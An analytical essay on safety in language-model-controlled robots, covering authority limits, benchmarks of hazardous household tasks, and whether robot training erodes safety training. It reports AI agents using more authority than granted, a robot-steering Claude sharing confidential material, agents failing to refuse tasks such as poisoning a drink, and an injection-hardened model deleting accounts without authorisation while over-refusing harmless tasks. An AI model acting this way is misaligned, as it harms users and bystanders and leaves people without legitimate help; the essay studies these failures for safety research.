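Understanding a request doesn't tell a robot whether the speaker is entitled to make it. "Bring me the tablets from the drawer" may be reasonable from the patient but not from a visiting child. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is what separates harmful actions from harmful text. A dangerous recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise and refuse it. The harm in an action $a$ depends on whether the authority it uses stays within the authority $A$ that the user granted:

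$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Li and Zhao say that $A$ is missing from what the model reads, so training can't make the model respect it. They want a separate program to check each action against a list of permissions. Their evidence comes from software agents, which often use more authority than they need even when nobody is attacking them. The strongest model they cite chose the wrong skill for more than a third of requests, and the models declined to act in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

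Their conclusion seems too strong, because people can state permissions in the instructions and a model can learn to follow them. A permission list would also be harder to write for a robot than for software, because the same movement can be harmless or harmful depending on what is nearby.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Chatbots have learned a good deal about privacy, consent and harm from text and safety training. The simplest way to give a robot these values is to have an unmodified language model control it by issuing commands. Even then, the model may behave differently than it does in conversation.

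The Physical AI Safety Institute's white paper describes a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which a user asked Claude for confidential material while Claude was steering a robot. Claude photographed the material with the robot's camera and shared the picture, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The institute concludes that Claude's training produced a shallow restriction that can fail outside a chat.

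That is one possible explanation. Another is that Claude didn't recognise that the material in front of the camera was confidential, which would make this a competence failure. A single demonstration can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by labelling the material clearly, asking Claude whether it was confidential, and then seeing whether it still took the photograph.

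*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test in simulated homes. Five models that handle images and text controlled household agents faced with 1,350 hazardous tasks in 45 scenes. Some tasks would harm a person, such as poisoning someone's drink, and others would damage the home or the robot. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent identified the objects in the scene, whether it refused or produced a complete plan, and whether it carried the plan out.

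The agents frequently failed to reject dangerous instructions. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would refuse. The separate scores are still useful because an agent can fail to carry out a plan when the simulator doesn't support the action. Counting that failure as caution would make an agent that tried to follow a dangerous instruction look safe.

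The ASIMOV benchmarks use accidents to study the problem. ASIMOV-2.0 draws on hospital injury records, which include realistic dangers that nobody could ethically stage with a robot. This is a sensible way to find hazards that designers might not think of. But recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee a safe plan, as Sharrock's demonstration may illustrate. The records also cover only injuries that sent someone to hospital, so they may miss harms such as a robot undressing a patient against their wishes.

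Research on software agents gives some support to the concern in the white paper about shallow restrictions. Li and Zhao describe a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. In one set of tests, it carried out unauthorised account deletions 78% of the time, whereas the original model had refused. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They had apparently learned to react to suspicious wording instead of to harm. A restriction tied to wording would be of little use to a robot that has to recognise harm from what it sees in a kitchen.

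### What robot training does to safety training

Most developers of general-purpose robots go further and train the language model itself to produce movements. This could weaken the model's safety training in several ways.

The first is that robot recordings normally show someone doing what the instruction asked. Training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$, the same imitation objective as before with the sign reversed. Suppose the model would refuse an instruction with probability $q$ and otherwise do exactly what the demonstrator did. Its loss is then

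$$-\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ is zero. Each recording therefore pushes the model towards compliance. This is what developers want for "fold the shirt", but the habit could spread to instructions the robot should refuse.

Safety training may also never have applied to movements. It made certain sentences less likely, and the tokens that now stand for movements had other uses at the time. Some designs produce movements with a separate network, called an action expert, which wasn't part of the chatbot. A policy that outputs only movements can't say no or explain itself. The closest it can come to refusing is to keep still, which isn't always safe.

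Robot training preserves some of what the original model learned. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* says that developers usually freeze the part of the model that processes images, or change it only lightly, to keep what it has learned. The white paper also examines the insides of VLAs and reports that concepts from the original model survive robot training and play a part in how the VLA reasons about behaviour. A robot may therefore still recognise a knife and a child, but that doesn't guarantee it will still treat the combination as a reason to stop.

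There is little direct evidence on this question. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* found that further training can weaken the safety of models that handle images and text, but those models weren't trained to control robots. The white paper relies on Sharrock's demonstration, in which Claude hadn't been retrained for robotics, and on the differences in design.

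A better test would compare one model before and after robot training. Researchers would give both versions the same harmful and harmless instructions, then record what each said and any movements it made. They would also need a third version, given an equal amount of harmless extra training on text, to check whether learning to move caused any differences. If the robot version refused in words but moved anyway, its safety training would still be affecting what it said but not what it did. If it no longer refused at all, robot training would have erased its safety training.

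Developers can add safety training for movements, as SafeVLA does, but this training mainly covers the hazards they include. A robot built on a language model can also start with that model's faults, such as a tendency to please whoever is speaking or to use more authority than it was given. It also has problems that text models don't, because its sensors can't detect consent and its safety training may not affect how it moves.
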